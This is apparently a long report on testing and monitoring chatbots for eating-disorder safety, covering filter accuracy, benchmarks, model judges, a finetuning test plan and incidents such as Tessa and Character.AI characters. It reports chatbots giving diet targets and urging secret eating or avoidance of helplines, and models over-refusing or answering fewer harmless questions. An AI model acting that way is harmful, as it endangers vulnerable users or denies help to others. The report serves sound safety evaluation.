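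Most of the researchers work for Verily, so its results need an outside check. The comparison was harder on Verily's filter in one respect, because it had to name the right kind of crisis, while any flag counted for the other two. But its advantage shrank on 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset about suicide and self-harm. Verily's filter caught 98.2% of crises and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages, while OpenAI's service caught 88.2% and wrongly flagged 10.1%.

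Results for medical questions vary just as much. Li and colleagues also tested filters on their 1,100 dangerous questions and on 1,000 harmless ones from medical exams. OpenAI's service caught 46% of the dangerous questions and flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 98.6% but flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. However, a filter's recall on one test is a poor guide to its recall on another. *Safety-Flag*, which uses a broader mix of harms, reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items.

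### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good filter can be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 2,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 1,800 harmful messages and misses 200. It also flags 1% of the 998,000 harmless messages, which is 9,980. Only 1,800 of the 11,780 flags are right, or about 15%. In general,

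share of flags that are right = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of messages that are harmful.

The result depends heavily on π, which varies between products. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with a mental health chatbot and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1%). At that rate, the same filter would be correct about 48% of the time. A general chatbot presumably has a lower rate, and a chatbot for people with eating disorders may have a much higher one.

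It depends just as much on f, which is easy to underestimate. Nelson and colleagues calculated how often flags would be right if 2% of messages came from people in crisis. For OpenAI's service, 89.5% of flags would be right at its error rates on the simulated messages, but 15.1% at its error rates on the NVIDIA dataset. The simulated harmless messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis.

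If the developer in the example blocks every flagged message, they turn away more than five harmless messages for each harmful one. Those 9,980 blocked harmless messages are unlikely to be a random sample of all harmless messages. Many will resemble the harmful ones because they come from people in recovery, worried parents or patients with a medical question.

Blocking can also replace a good answer with a useless one. When Li and colleagues put the small version of Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers to the study's dangerous questions fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe, helpful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The model already handled nearly all of these questions safely, so the filter mostly removed its careful explanations.

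Human review would avoid many wrongful blocks, but checking the 11,780 flagged messages at two minutes each would take nearly 400 hours. Reviewers would also read thousands of private messages from people who had done nothing wrong. A slower, more accurate filter could check the flags first. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, 2,618 messages would remain, and 62% of them would be harmful. The two filters together would catch 81% of the harmful messages instead of 90%. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally, using small, fast classifiers to select what its slower policy-reading model examines.

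Offering a helpline is the easiest response to justify when most of a filter's flags are wrong. Someone who asked about meal planning can ignore the message as long as they also get their answer. Some laws also now require chatbots to refer people in crisis to support services. But the message doesn't make a dangerous diet plan above it any safer, and people who see it constantly may stop noticing it.

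A developer can set a different threshold on the same score for each of the three responses. The system could add a helpline at a fairly low score, send the exchange for review at a higher one, and block the answer only at a very high one. For a borderline score, the developer could also have the model write a more careful reply, which would suit Ellen better than a block.

### Typical failures

Filters are weakest when advice is generally harmless but harmful to the person reading it, like the diet plan for Ellen. A filter that checks only the reply can't detect this harm. One that also receives her question may still pass the plan if its categories cover only encouragement of an illness. A policy-reading filter could have a rule about diet advice to people who mention guilt or secrecy, but the tests above don't show how well that would work.

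Filters can also miss messages that use coded language. Slang or masked wording appeared in only 8.6% of the crisis messages that Nelson and colleagues tested, and they don't report recall for those messages separately. They do call for test sets that keep up with changing slang. In June 2026, OpenAI's moderation model was still the version from September 2024, so it may well have missed expressions that had become common since then.

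Harm can also build up over many turns. A user might ask whether it is all right to skip one snack, then another, then a meal, and get a mild, agreeable answer each time. A filter that checks only the latest message might never flag anything. Nelson and colleagues tested only single messages, and Waibl and colleagues excluded long exchanges aimed at drawing out harmful answers.

When a filter checks every message and acts on any flag, the chance of a false flag grows with the length of the conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, and if errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Scoring the whole conversation from time to time, with a threshold chosen for whole conversations, probably makes more sense.

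Filters can also block conversations that help people recover. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three filters on 258 therapy conversations. Llama Guard 3 marked 28% of the annotations as unsafe, compared with 2% for OpenAI's service and 1% for Google's ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", because therapists give advice. A developer could prevent most of these flags by removing that category.

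The low rates for the other two filters are encouraging, but they don't show how a filter would treat Tom's messages. These would mention anorexia, weight and fear of eating, as harmful messages also do. For harmless examples, Waibl and colleagues used everyday requests, Li and colleagues used exam questions, and Nelson and colleagues used mostly questions about routine health matters. A developer would need to collect real recovery messages, with permission, and measure how often the filter wrongly flags them.

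### Checking uploaded training data

A company that finetunes models for its customers can check the training data before training and the model afterwards. Microsoft described both checks in its documentation for the Azure cloud service in early 2025. Azure scans uploaded data for several kinds of harm, including self-harm, and the finetuning job fails if any content exceeds a set severity level. Azure then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

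OpenAI appears to do much the same, although the evidence comes from customers' posts on its developer forum. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user quotes a message from OpenAI rejecting a fine-tuning file because too many of its examples broke the company's policies or tried to produce forbidden output. The user had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation service, which flagged none of them, so the upload check may be stricter. Another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a finished model failing OpenAI's safety tests.

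Upload checks can also obstruct safety work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help after Azure rejected examples of violence that an organisation needed to train a classifier. Someone building a filter for pro-eating-disorder content could run into the same problem, because the filter has to learn from harmful posts.

An upload check might also wrongly let these posts through, since it may be no better at recognising them than the filters Nelson and colleagues tested. Even a perfect check wouldn't be enough, because harmless examples can weaken refusals too. Testing the finished model is therefore the more important of the two checks, provided the test includes questions about food and weight.

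### Downloaded models

An open-weight model has none of this protection unless the person running it adds some. The downloaded weights include whatever refusals the model has learned, but a filter is a separate program. Meta publishes Llama Guard 4 as a separate model with 12 billion weights, and an operator has to install it and decide what happens when it flags something. Some companies don't make their filters available to outsiders, which is why Waibl and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

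Cost is rarely a good reason to go without a filter. In tests, Qwen3Guard took about a fifth of a second per request and cost roughly 13 cents per 1,000 requests, and OpenAI's moderation service is free, so a small clinic could afford either. But someone who has deliberately finetuned a model to glorify an illness has no reason to install a filter, and the company that published the original weights can't add one to that person's copy.

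### The same requests to ten image generators

Products also differ greatly when a company does control the whole system. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards*, sent the same 100 requests to ten image generators in May 2025. The requests asked for pictures that promoted tanning beds, vaping, teenage smoking or drinking in pregnancy, or that stigmatised overweight people. Reve produced harmful images for 98 of the 100 requests and ChatGPT for none. When the researchers removed the harmful part of each request, both produced a picture every time, so ChatGPT wasn't refusing everything. Those harmless requests were very plain, however, so little can be inferred from them about how ChatGPT would treat a borderline request.

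The researchers tested each product from the outside, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from filters and how much from the models' refusals. None of the requests concerned eating disorders, and the companies may have changed their products since. Even a careful company's safeguards may not cover all its products. In June 2025, the researchers gave 50 similar requests to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which produced harmful videos for 26 of them.

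## Testing a model before release

*Beyond Simulations* reports several tests of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In one test of openly dangerous requests, some of them about eating disorders, the models responded appropriately almost every time. In another, between 18% and 58% of their answers about eating disorders were harmful. A developer who saw only the first result would have missed this problem.

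Test designers have to decide whether to use real or invented questions, how long the conversations should last, what to tell the model about the user, and who grades the answers. These decisions can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### Thirty prompts, 100 times each

The test that found high rates of harmful answers uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ten on each of three topics. *Beyond Simulations* gave each prompt 100 times to each of three OpenAI models and used a model judge to decide which answers were harmful. It also tested Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. OpenAI has since released newer models.

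| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 |

Ash did best on every topic, but four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, so the company was largely testing its own product. For eating disorders, the abstract compares Ash's 8.4% with GPT-5.2's 54% but leaves out GPT-5's 18%. None of the percentages in the table come from the 20,000 real conversations mentioned in the paper's title. Those were all with Ash, and the researchers checked them only for suicide and self-injury.

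Ash may also score well partly because it answers fewer questions. In a separate test of 30 questions about suicide, all three GPT models always gave direct answers to the questions that clinicians considered very low risk. Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers didn't run a similar test with harmless questions about food, so it's unclear how much of Ash's result for eating disorders comes from telling harmful questions from harmless ones rather than from answering less often.

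Repeating each prompt 100 times makes the results look more certain than they are. With q questions, each asked n times, the standard error of the average harm rate is roughly

SE = √(σ_q² / q + σ_r² / (qn))

Here σ_q measures how much the harm rate varies from question to question, and σ_r how much it varies between repeated answers to the same question. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose five of ten questions always draw a harmful answer and the other five never do. The harm rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, however often the researchers repeat the questions. If they treated the 1,000 answers as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points. Repeats can't replace a wider range of questions, but they can reveal a dangerous answer that a model gives only one time in 50.

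### Real questions and invented ones

Invented test questions can cover every category of harm, and their writers know what a good answer should contain. But these questions often state the danger too plainly, as in the test that nearly all the GPT-5 models passed. Questions from real users are more ambiguous, so they are better for testing whether a model notices that a user is vulnerable when the user doesn't say so.

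Most of the real questions available to researchers were not written for a chatbot. Yim and colleagues used 3,634 pre-pandemic posts that people wrote to other members of Reddit communities. Someone might write more openly to a chatbot than to a forum, or give it less background. Old public posts may also be in the pretraining data of the models being tested.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 2,046 messages, chosen from about 239,000 in 12 public mental health datasets. They had five models answer each message three times, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five models, which are older than the current ones, handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

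The researchers also compared how well three models sorted messages by type of crisis. GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with the human experts, so the researchers used it to label the whole test set, yet it was among the models that gave markedly more unsafe answers. Evidently, a model that can classify a crisis won't necessarily respond well to the person in it.

The main limitation for someone in this field is that the list of categories doesn't include eating disorders. It covers suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse and risk-taking, so Ellen's message about guilt and secret dieting would probably count as no crisis.

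### The same question with and without a profile

The most informative published test on eating disorders is *Safer for Whom?*, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026. They used a small language model to find posts on an online forum that asked for help or advice, picked 100 at random, and removed the very short ones, which left 97 questions. The paper calls the forum both a support forum and a pro-anorexia community, so it is unclear how many of the questions came from people trying to recover, who need different answers from people pursuing the illness.

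The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B each question on its own, then again with each of 16 short user profiles written like social media bios. Each profile gave two of three facts: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and whether body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, was low or high. About 70% of the profiles also indicated an eating disorder, for example by saying the person was relapsing. Each model therefore received 1,649 prompts (97 questions × 17 versions). Because the question stayed the same, any consistent difference between the answers should come from the profile.

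A profile roughly halved the share of high-risk answers and raised average safety scores by six to eight points, to 82.8% for GLM, 79.5% for Gemma and 67.7% for Qwen. The choice of model mattered more, since Qwen with a profile still scored lower than either of the others without one.

For profiles that indicated an eating disorder, the gain was 10 to 14 points. Most profiles indicated one, so the others can't have helped much and may even have made answers less safe.

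Telling the models that the user had an eating disorder did not always improve their scores. Scores fell for narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders, one of the seven categories of harm that Winecoff and Klyman developed with experts. The models gave more cautious advice but often did not challenge a misconception in the question.

Body size made the largest difference to how safe the answers were. Answers to low-BMI profiles were about 15 points safer than answers to high-BMI profiles for Gemma and GLM, and 25 points safer for Qwen. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern fits the stereotype of a person with an eating disorder as a thin, White woman.

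Part of the BMI gap is probably justified. The profiles also gave a target BMI, and wanting to lose weight is a clear sign of illness in an underweight person but may not be in a heavier one. But all the questions came from the same forum, and many of the heavier profiles explicitly described the person as having an eating disorder, so a 25-point gap is hard to defend on clinical grounds. A developer who tested only with thin, female users would miss the gap.

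The three models refused only 0.04% of the time, or about two of the 4,947 answers. Counting refusals, as Pucci and colleagues did, revealed a good deal about older models but would have revealed almost nothing about these.

### What a child's age changes

Telling a model the user's age has a similar effect to giving it a profile. KORA, a public benchmark of how safely models treat children, covers 26 risks across three age groups, from 7 to 17. One language model writes the scenarios, and another plays the child. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* used an earlier version with 25 risks and found that models failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. When the testers told each model that it was talking to a child of a particular age, every model improved, by 26 points on average.

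The models could already give safer answers to children but often didn't by default. Many children won't give their age, so a developer can't rely on this ability in a finished product. It makes sense to test both with and without the user's age, as Wang and colleagues did with their profiles, and to treat the result without it as more realistic for an anonymous service.

Newer models were not always safer. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored below GPT-5.2, so a developer can't assume that a finetuned model will score as well as an earlier version.

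KORA is less useful for eating disorders because it groups them with self-harm. A model could raise its score in that category by handling suicide better and still give a teenager a harmful diet. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes a newer test, built with KORA's tools, that divides these risks more finely and includes teenagers who want to disguise restrictive eating.

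### Working out the safety score

Wang and colleagues had a version of Claude rate every answer as low, medium or high risk in each of the seven categories. A low rating earns two points, a medium rating one and a high rating none. The score is the share of the possible points that the answer earned:

safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / (K × s_max)

Here sₖ is the number of points an answer earns in category k, K is the number of categories (seven) and s_max is the maximum per category (two). For example, an answer with four low ratings, two medium and one high earns 8 + 2 + 0 = 10 of the 14 possible points, a score of 71%.

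The most serious failures can be missed in the average. An answer that helps a user hide an illness but does well in the other six categories scores 12 out of 14, or 86%. A bland answer rated medium in every category scores only 50%, although most clinicians would presumably prefer it. Developers who use this score should also report how many answers have at least one high rating.

Some categories are also easier to score well in than others. The three models scored best on symptom concealment. This may be because they avoid helping people hide an illness, or because few of the 97 questions gave them an opportunity to do so.

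The written standards suit vulnerable users better than the general public. Under these standards, a warning doesn't excuse harmful advice, which is sensible because it stops partial refusals from passing. But to earn a low rating for diet advice, a model has to decline to give a personal plan and explain that general guidance may not suit the user. Sensible general advice to Maya about losing weight could easily get a medium rating. A developer who trained a model to get the best ratings would probably make it less useful to her.

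The score leaves out refusals, which Wang and colleagues report separately. This made no difference here because there were hardly any, but if a model refused half the questions, its score would cover only the half it answered.

### Scripts, actors and simulated patients

A user might not mention feeling guilty until their fifth message. A single question can't test whether a model changes its advice at that point, so several groups have tested models with whole conversations.

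The simplest way to test a model is to write the user's messages in advance. For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts for ten fictional young people aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, some were worried about their bodies, and two appeared to have an eating disorder. People with experience of eating disorders helped finalise the scripts, and the researchers checked that the language was simple enough for those ages. They ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant, in December 2023 and January 2024.

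Neither chatbot is still in use, but their failures are familiar. They discouraged crash diets and recommended talking to an adult, yet they often presented weight loss as part of being healthy. They also gave lists of advice without asking for more information. The researchers found these problems by reading the 20 transcripts closely, and a single score would not have shown them. Fixed scripts make it easy to compare two models because both receive the same messages, but the next message stays the same even if the chatbot has just asked the child a good question.

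Tests often use a model to grade the replies, but clinicians can also do it. For mPACT, which the company mpathic announced in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), licensed clinicians designed conversations with obvious and subtle signs of risk. Trained clinicians then graded whether the model noticed the risk, understood it and responded well. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the suicide test alone used 300 conversations of 10 to 15 turns, and 50 clinicians helped design it.

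All six models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, mostly because they missed risks that users presented as discipline or healthy living. GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall on eating disorders. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled severe cases better than subtle ones. GPT-5.2 often gave supportive replies but was also the most likely to provide harmful information, so a test that counted only supportive behaviour would have ranked it too highly. All three are older than the current models.

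mPACT is more convincing than most tests of this kind because it uses clinicians throughout. However, mpathic earns money by helping leading AI companies improve their models, and it says that some of the models it tested may belong to its clients. mPACT's scoring also gives more weight to high-risk conversations. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the worst outcomes, but it could make a failure with someone like Ellen count for less.

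Language models can play the user much more cheaply than people can. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe 810 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They combined five conditions, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played these users, with instructions to provoke unsafe behaviour. Each user talked to nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns per conversation. The conversations appeared in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* report, which Sina's *Nat. Med* (2026) covered in August.

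The chatbots' behaviour became more worrying as conversations went on. This was partly due to the test design, since the simulated user kept pushing for a failure and the conversation could stop once it got one. Another experiment gives better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

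None of the 30 simulated users had an eating disorder, so the rates don't apply to people who do. The method could be used for them, but it isn't easy to do well. When Wang and colleagues tried simulated users in a pilot, the conversations drifted away from the original question, and the team went back to single questions. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated patients stay in character over many turns.

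The table compares how these tests work.

| Test | User's messages | Turns | Grader | Separate result for eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions with profiles | Real posts, invented profiles | One | Model judge | Yes |
| Crisis messages | Public datasets | One | Model judge | No |
| mPACT | Clinicians | Many | Clinicians | Yes |
| KORA | Simulated children | Many | Model judge | No, combined with self-harm |
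| Adolescent personas | Fixed scripts | Many | Researchers | Yes, but only 20 transcripts |
| The 810 conversations | Simulated patients | Up to ten | Model judge | No |

### How far to trust the grader

A model judge can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, so most large tests use one. Wang and colleagues checked theirs against a clinician who specialises in eating disorders. The clinician rated 90 answers in all seven categories, and the researchers compared 628 of these ratings with the judge's using a weighted form of kappa:

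κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of ratings for which the judge chose level i and the clinician chose level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ, the penalty for disagreement, is 0 if the ratings match, 0.25 if they are one level apart, and 1 if one is low and the other high.

The result was 0.77, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.453 that Chu and colleagues' annotators reached, because plain kappa gives every disagreement equal weight. Agreement was weakest on stereotyped views of eating disorders (0.54) and symptom concealment (0.62).

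The judge gave a lower risk rating than the clinician in 18% of cases and a higher one in 7%. If all those disagreements were by one level, the judge's leniency would have raised the average safety score by about 5.5 points, nearly as much as adding a profile did. The comparison between answers with and without profiles is more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as the judge was equally lenient with both, but Wang and colleagues checked its ratings only on answers without profiles.

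Another weakness of the check was that the clinician saw only the answer, while the judge also saw the question. This could explain some of the disagreement, especially about concealment, where what the user wants is often clear from the question.

A second clinician might also have disagreed with the first. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute training session, then had them rate 360 chatbot answers on topics that included distorted body image. The psychiatrists scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure of agreement where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

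Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists' ratings differed because of their priorities, not simply because of carelessness. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. If one gives an answer 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 represents neither view.

Disagreement among clinicians also affects what a developer can expect of a model judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge with 27 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between clinicians. They fairly conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a single clinician, but this is not a strong endorsement when agreement is so low.

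A model used as a judge might also give better scores to models from its own company. In the same study, Claude models played the users and graded the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated safest. When GPT-5 replaced them in both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 out of 10, where lower is better. This was still below the 3.02 that the next-best chatbot received in the original test, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. But the researchers describe repeating the test only for Claude, so the 1.9 and the 3.02 came from different graders and favouritism can't be ruled out.

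### The model and the product

Most of these tests send messages straight to a model through the developer interface. A finished product may also have a system prompt, a content filter and a memory of earlier chats. It can be safer than the model alone or more dangerous, particularly if its designers want it to act as a friend.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots as a user would find them. One researcher posed as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, a substance use problem or an experience of sexual assault. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They rated 83% of the conversations with general assistants as fully appropriate, but only 22% of those with companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner. The study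 didn't cover eating disorders, and the products may have changed since.

KORA now also tests finished apps through their real interfaces, with 104 conversations per app. That is only four for each of the 26 risks, so a good overall result is almost no evidence about how an app handles eating disorders.

### A test plan for a finetuned model

Suppose a developer has finetuned a nutrition chatbot on cleaned forum posts and wants to know whether this made it more dangerous. They should give the same prompts to the finetuned model and the original model, with the same system prompt and settings. A published score for the original model can't replace this test, because it came from different questions and a different grader. If possible, they should also test a copy of the original model finetuned on a similar amount of ordinary text about cooking. This would help show whether any damage comes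 from the posts or from finetuning in general.

The developer could start with 200 questions that don't appear in the training data. These might be 50 ordinary questions like Maya's, 50 with signs of risk like Ellen's, 50 from people who, like Tom, say they are ill or recovering, and 50 openly dangerous requests. Clinicians and people who have had an eating disorder should check the wording. Some questions should appear in several versions that differ only in the user's weight, gender or age.

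Finetuning can change more than a model's answers about food, so the developer also needs to test it with general harmful requests to check refusals, open questions on unrelated subjects to check for emergent misalignment, and prompts laid out like the training examples. If the training posts came from a community, a few requests to write a post would show whether the model has picked up the community's attitude. Medical exams are a poor substitute, since they showed almost none of the damage in Epifano's experiments.

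Each model should answer every question about ten times. The developer can then work out, for each question, how much the share of high-risk answers changed after finetuning. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the average change is

d ± 2s / √q

where d is the average change, s is the standard deviation of the changes and q is the number of questions. Suppose the share of high-risk answers rises from 6% to 11% and s is 20 percentage points. With 200 questions, the interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the model has probably become more dangerous. For Ellen's group alone, with 50 questions, the interval would be about twice as wide. A developer who cares most about that group should write more questions for it instead of adding repeats.

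This interval applies to only one finetuned model. Because the random seed also affects safety, the developer should ideally repeat the finetuning with two or three seeds. If only one version will be released, they need to test that exact version.

A model judge can grade the 4,000 answers, but clinicians should check a random sample that includes answers the judge did not mark as high risk. Suppose the judge marks 220 of the finetuned model's 2,000 answers as high risk. Two clinicians read 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,780, seeing the whole exchange but not which model wrote the answer. They agree that 90 of the marked answers are high risk, as are five of the unmarked ones. Applying those rates to all 2,000 answers gives an estimate of 198 + 89 = 287 high-risk answers, or about 14% instead of 11%. The developer should make the same correction for the original model, because the judge's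 error rates may differ between the two models.

The test should include conversations as well as single questions. A few dozen scripted conversations would show whether the advice changes when a sign of risk appears late, and clinicians could hold some live conversations with both models. Even if 300 independent conversations produce no dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations).

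The developer should decide in advance which test results would stop the release. These might include any usable help with hiding an illness, or a clear rise in high-risk answers to people like Ellen. The developer should also set a limit on refusals and needless warnings for people like Maya and Tom.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, the model has to pass its tests without a content filter. If the model will only be part of an app, the developer should test the complete app as well. The developer should also hold back some test questions until the final check. Otherwise, after several rounds of fixes, the model may do well mainly because the developer has adjusted it to those questions.

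## Monitoring and legal duties after release

A test before release covers one version of a chatbot and the questions its designers thought of. After release, the public asks other questions and suppliers change the software, so whoever runs the chatbot has to keep checking what it tells people. In 2023 an American charity learned from a user's complaint that its chatbot was giving diet tips to people with eating disorders.

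### How Tessa came to give diet advice

Researchers built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). The version they tested could only choose from prewritten replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said this design kept it from going "off the rails".

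Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the charity NEDA, added a question-and-answer feature in 2022 that used generative AI to write new replies. Its head, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it.

NEDA then decided to close its helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource, though Thompson later said these were separate decisions. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to KFF Health News. Sharon Maxwell, the activist who went undiagnosed for 19 years, tried the chatbot in May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and after a few more questions it gave her targets for eating less and losing weight.

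As Maxwell pointed out, most people would find such advice harmless. Ellen's chatbot made the same mistake when it gave her a diet plan, but there were only hints that she was at risk. Tessa's operators knew its audience was at risk because they had built it for those people.

NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's complaint and later deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that the charity also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's opening question, which was what a new user might ask. A psychologist who tried Tessa got similar weight-loss language, according to Gizmodo.

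### The earlier warnings

Tessa had shown problems before Maxwell's complaint. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) quote an exchange from earlier research on Tessa in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa cheerfully encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. Sharp and colleagues argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary algorithm that varied its responses.

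In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, complained that Tessa was sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA complained in early 2023 about a reply from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

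If Rauws is right, NEDA reported a generated reply months before it said it hadn't known about the feature. Both accounts could be true, since staff might have reported a bad reply without knowing what had produced it. Either way, Cass and NEDA seem to have treated each complaint as one faulty answer to fix. Neither has said anything publicly to suggest that it searched past conversations for similar answers. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and as Maxwell pointed out, outsiders can't tell how many received harmful advice.

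### What an operator should log and review

An operator can answer that question only if it has kept the conversations and the versions of the model, system prompt and filter that produced each reply. Cass evidently had some records, because Rauws cited user privacy when he declined to describe the early 2023 incident. NEDA also needed access to those records, and a contract that required its approval before Cass changed how Tessa produced its replies.

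Any such change also calls for new tests. Tessa's creators had run a randomised trial of the chatbot, but by 2023 people were using a different version from the one tested. Sharp and colleagues warn that results for one version may not hold after an upgrade.

Reviewers should read the conversations that the content filter flags, and also a random sample of the rest, since the filter will have missed some. If a share p of replies is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n replies includes at least one is

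P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one reply in 200 is harmful, a sample of 200 replies has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. A small charity could review 600 replies in the first weeks after an upgrade, when checking is most needed.

Reviewers will read people's private accounts of their health, so the operator should tell users about the review, remove names where possible, restrict who can read the logs and delete them on a schedule. The operator also needs a way for users to report bad replies and someone with the authority to act on a report the same day.

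An operator can respond without shutting down the whole system. Cass could presumably have turned off the generative feature and kept the prewritten programme, after checking the script for other advice about snacks. When an operator withdraws a system, its users still need help. Ostroff asked what would happen to the people who had relied on NEDA, now that both the helpline and the chatbot were gone. NEDA pointed to a screening tool and a map of resources, which can't replace a conversation with a trained volunteer.

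### Characters that users wrote

Character.AI lets users create and share chatbot characters. In November 2024, reporters from Futurism opened an account with a stated age of 16 and found characters that posed as weight-loss coaches. One encouraged them after they gave it a healthy current weight and a goal weight that would have made them dangerously underweight. Another told them a healthy weight was too high and encouraged them to eat in secret. A "boyfriend" character that claimed to specialise in supporting people with eating disorders told them not to call a helpline and dismissed doctors as ignorant.

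A character's written description works much like a system prompt, so the creators didn't need to finetune anything. Careful data curation and checks on uploaded training data would not have prevented this. Character.AI could have checked the descriptions, filtered the replies and refused to let the model play such a role.

The company's terms already banned content that glorifies eating disorders. It told Futurism that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it moderated them using blocklists and user reports. Yet the reporters found the coaches with simple searches, and one had more than 13,900 chats. After they sent the company a list, it removed some characters and left others online. Graphika also lists harmful user-made characters, including some that promote eating disorders and some that imitate school shooters.

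These characters are easier to monitor than Tessa in one respect, because each is a single source of many bad conversations and removing it ends them all. An operator could review every character that passes a certain number of chats, starting with those that mention weight, food or therapy. In October 2025 Character.AI announced a much broader measure. It would end open-ended chats for users under 18, which depends on the company knowing its users' ages.

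### What clinicians see, and what nobody has measured

People with eating disorders also use general chatbots. Chatterjee and Rascoe reported for NPR on 6 December that the advice could make their conditions worse (*People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, 2026). In September, Kaitlin Slaven of the Eating Recovery Center told a Baltimore television station that parents may not know this is happening. Psychologists there were warning that children were using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach", according to the center's *Parents may not know* (2026). The center sells treatment for eating disorders, so it has an interest in the subject, but its staff are also well placed to observe the problem.

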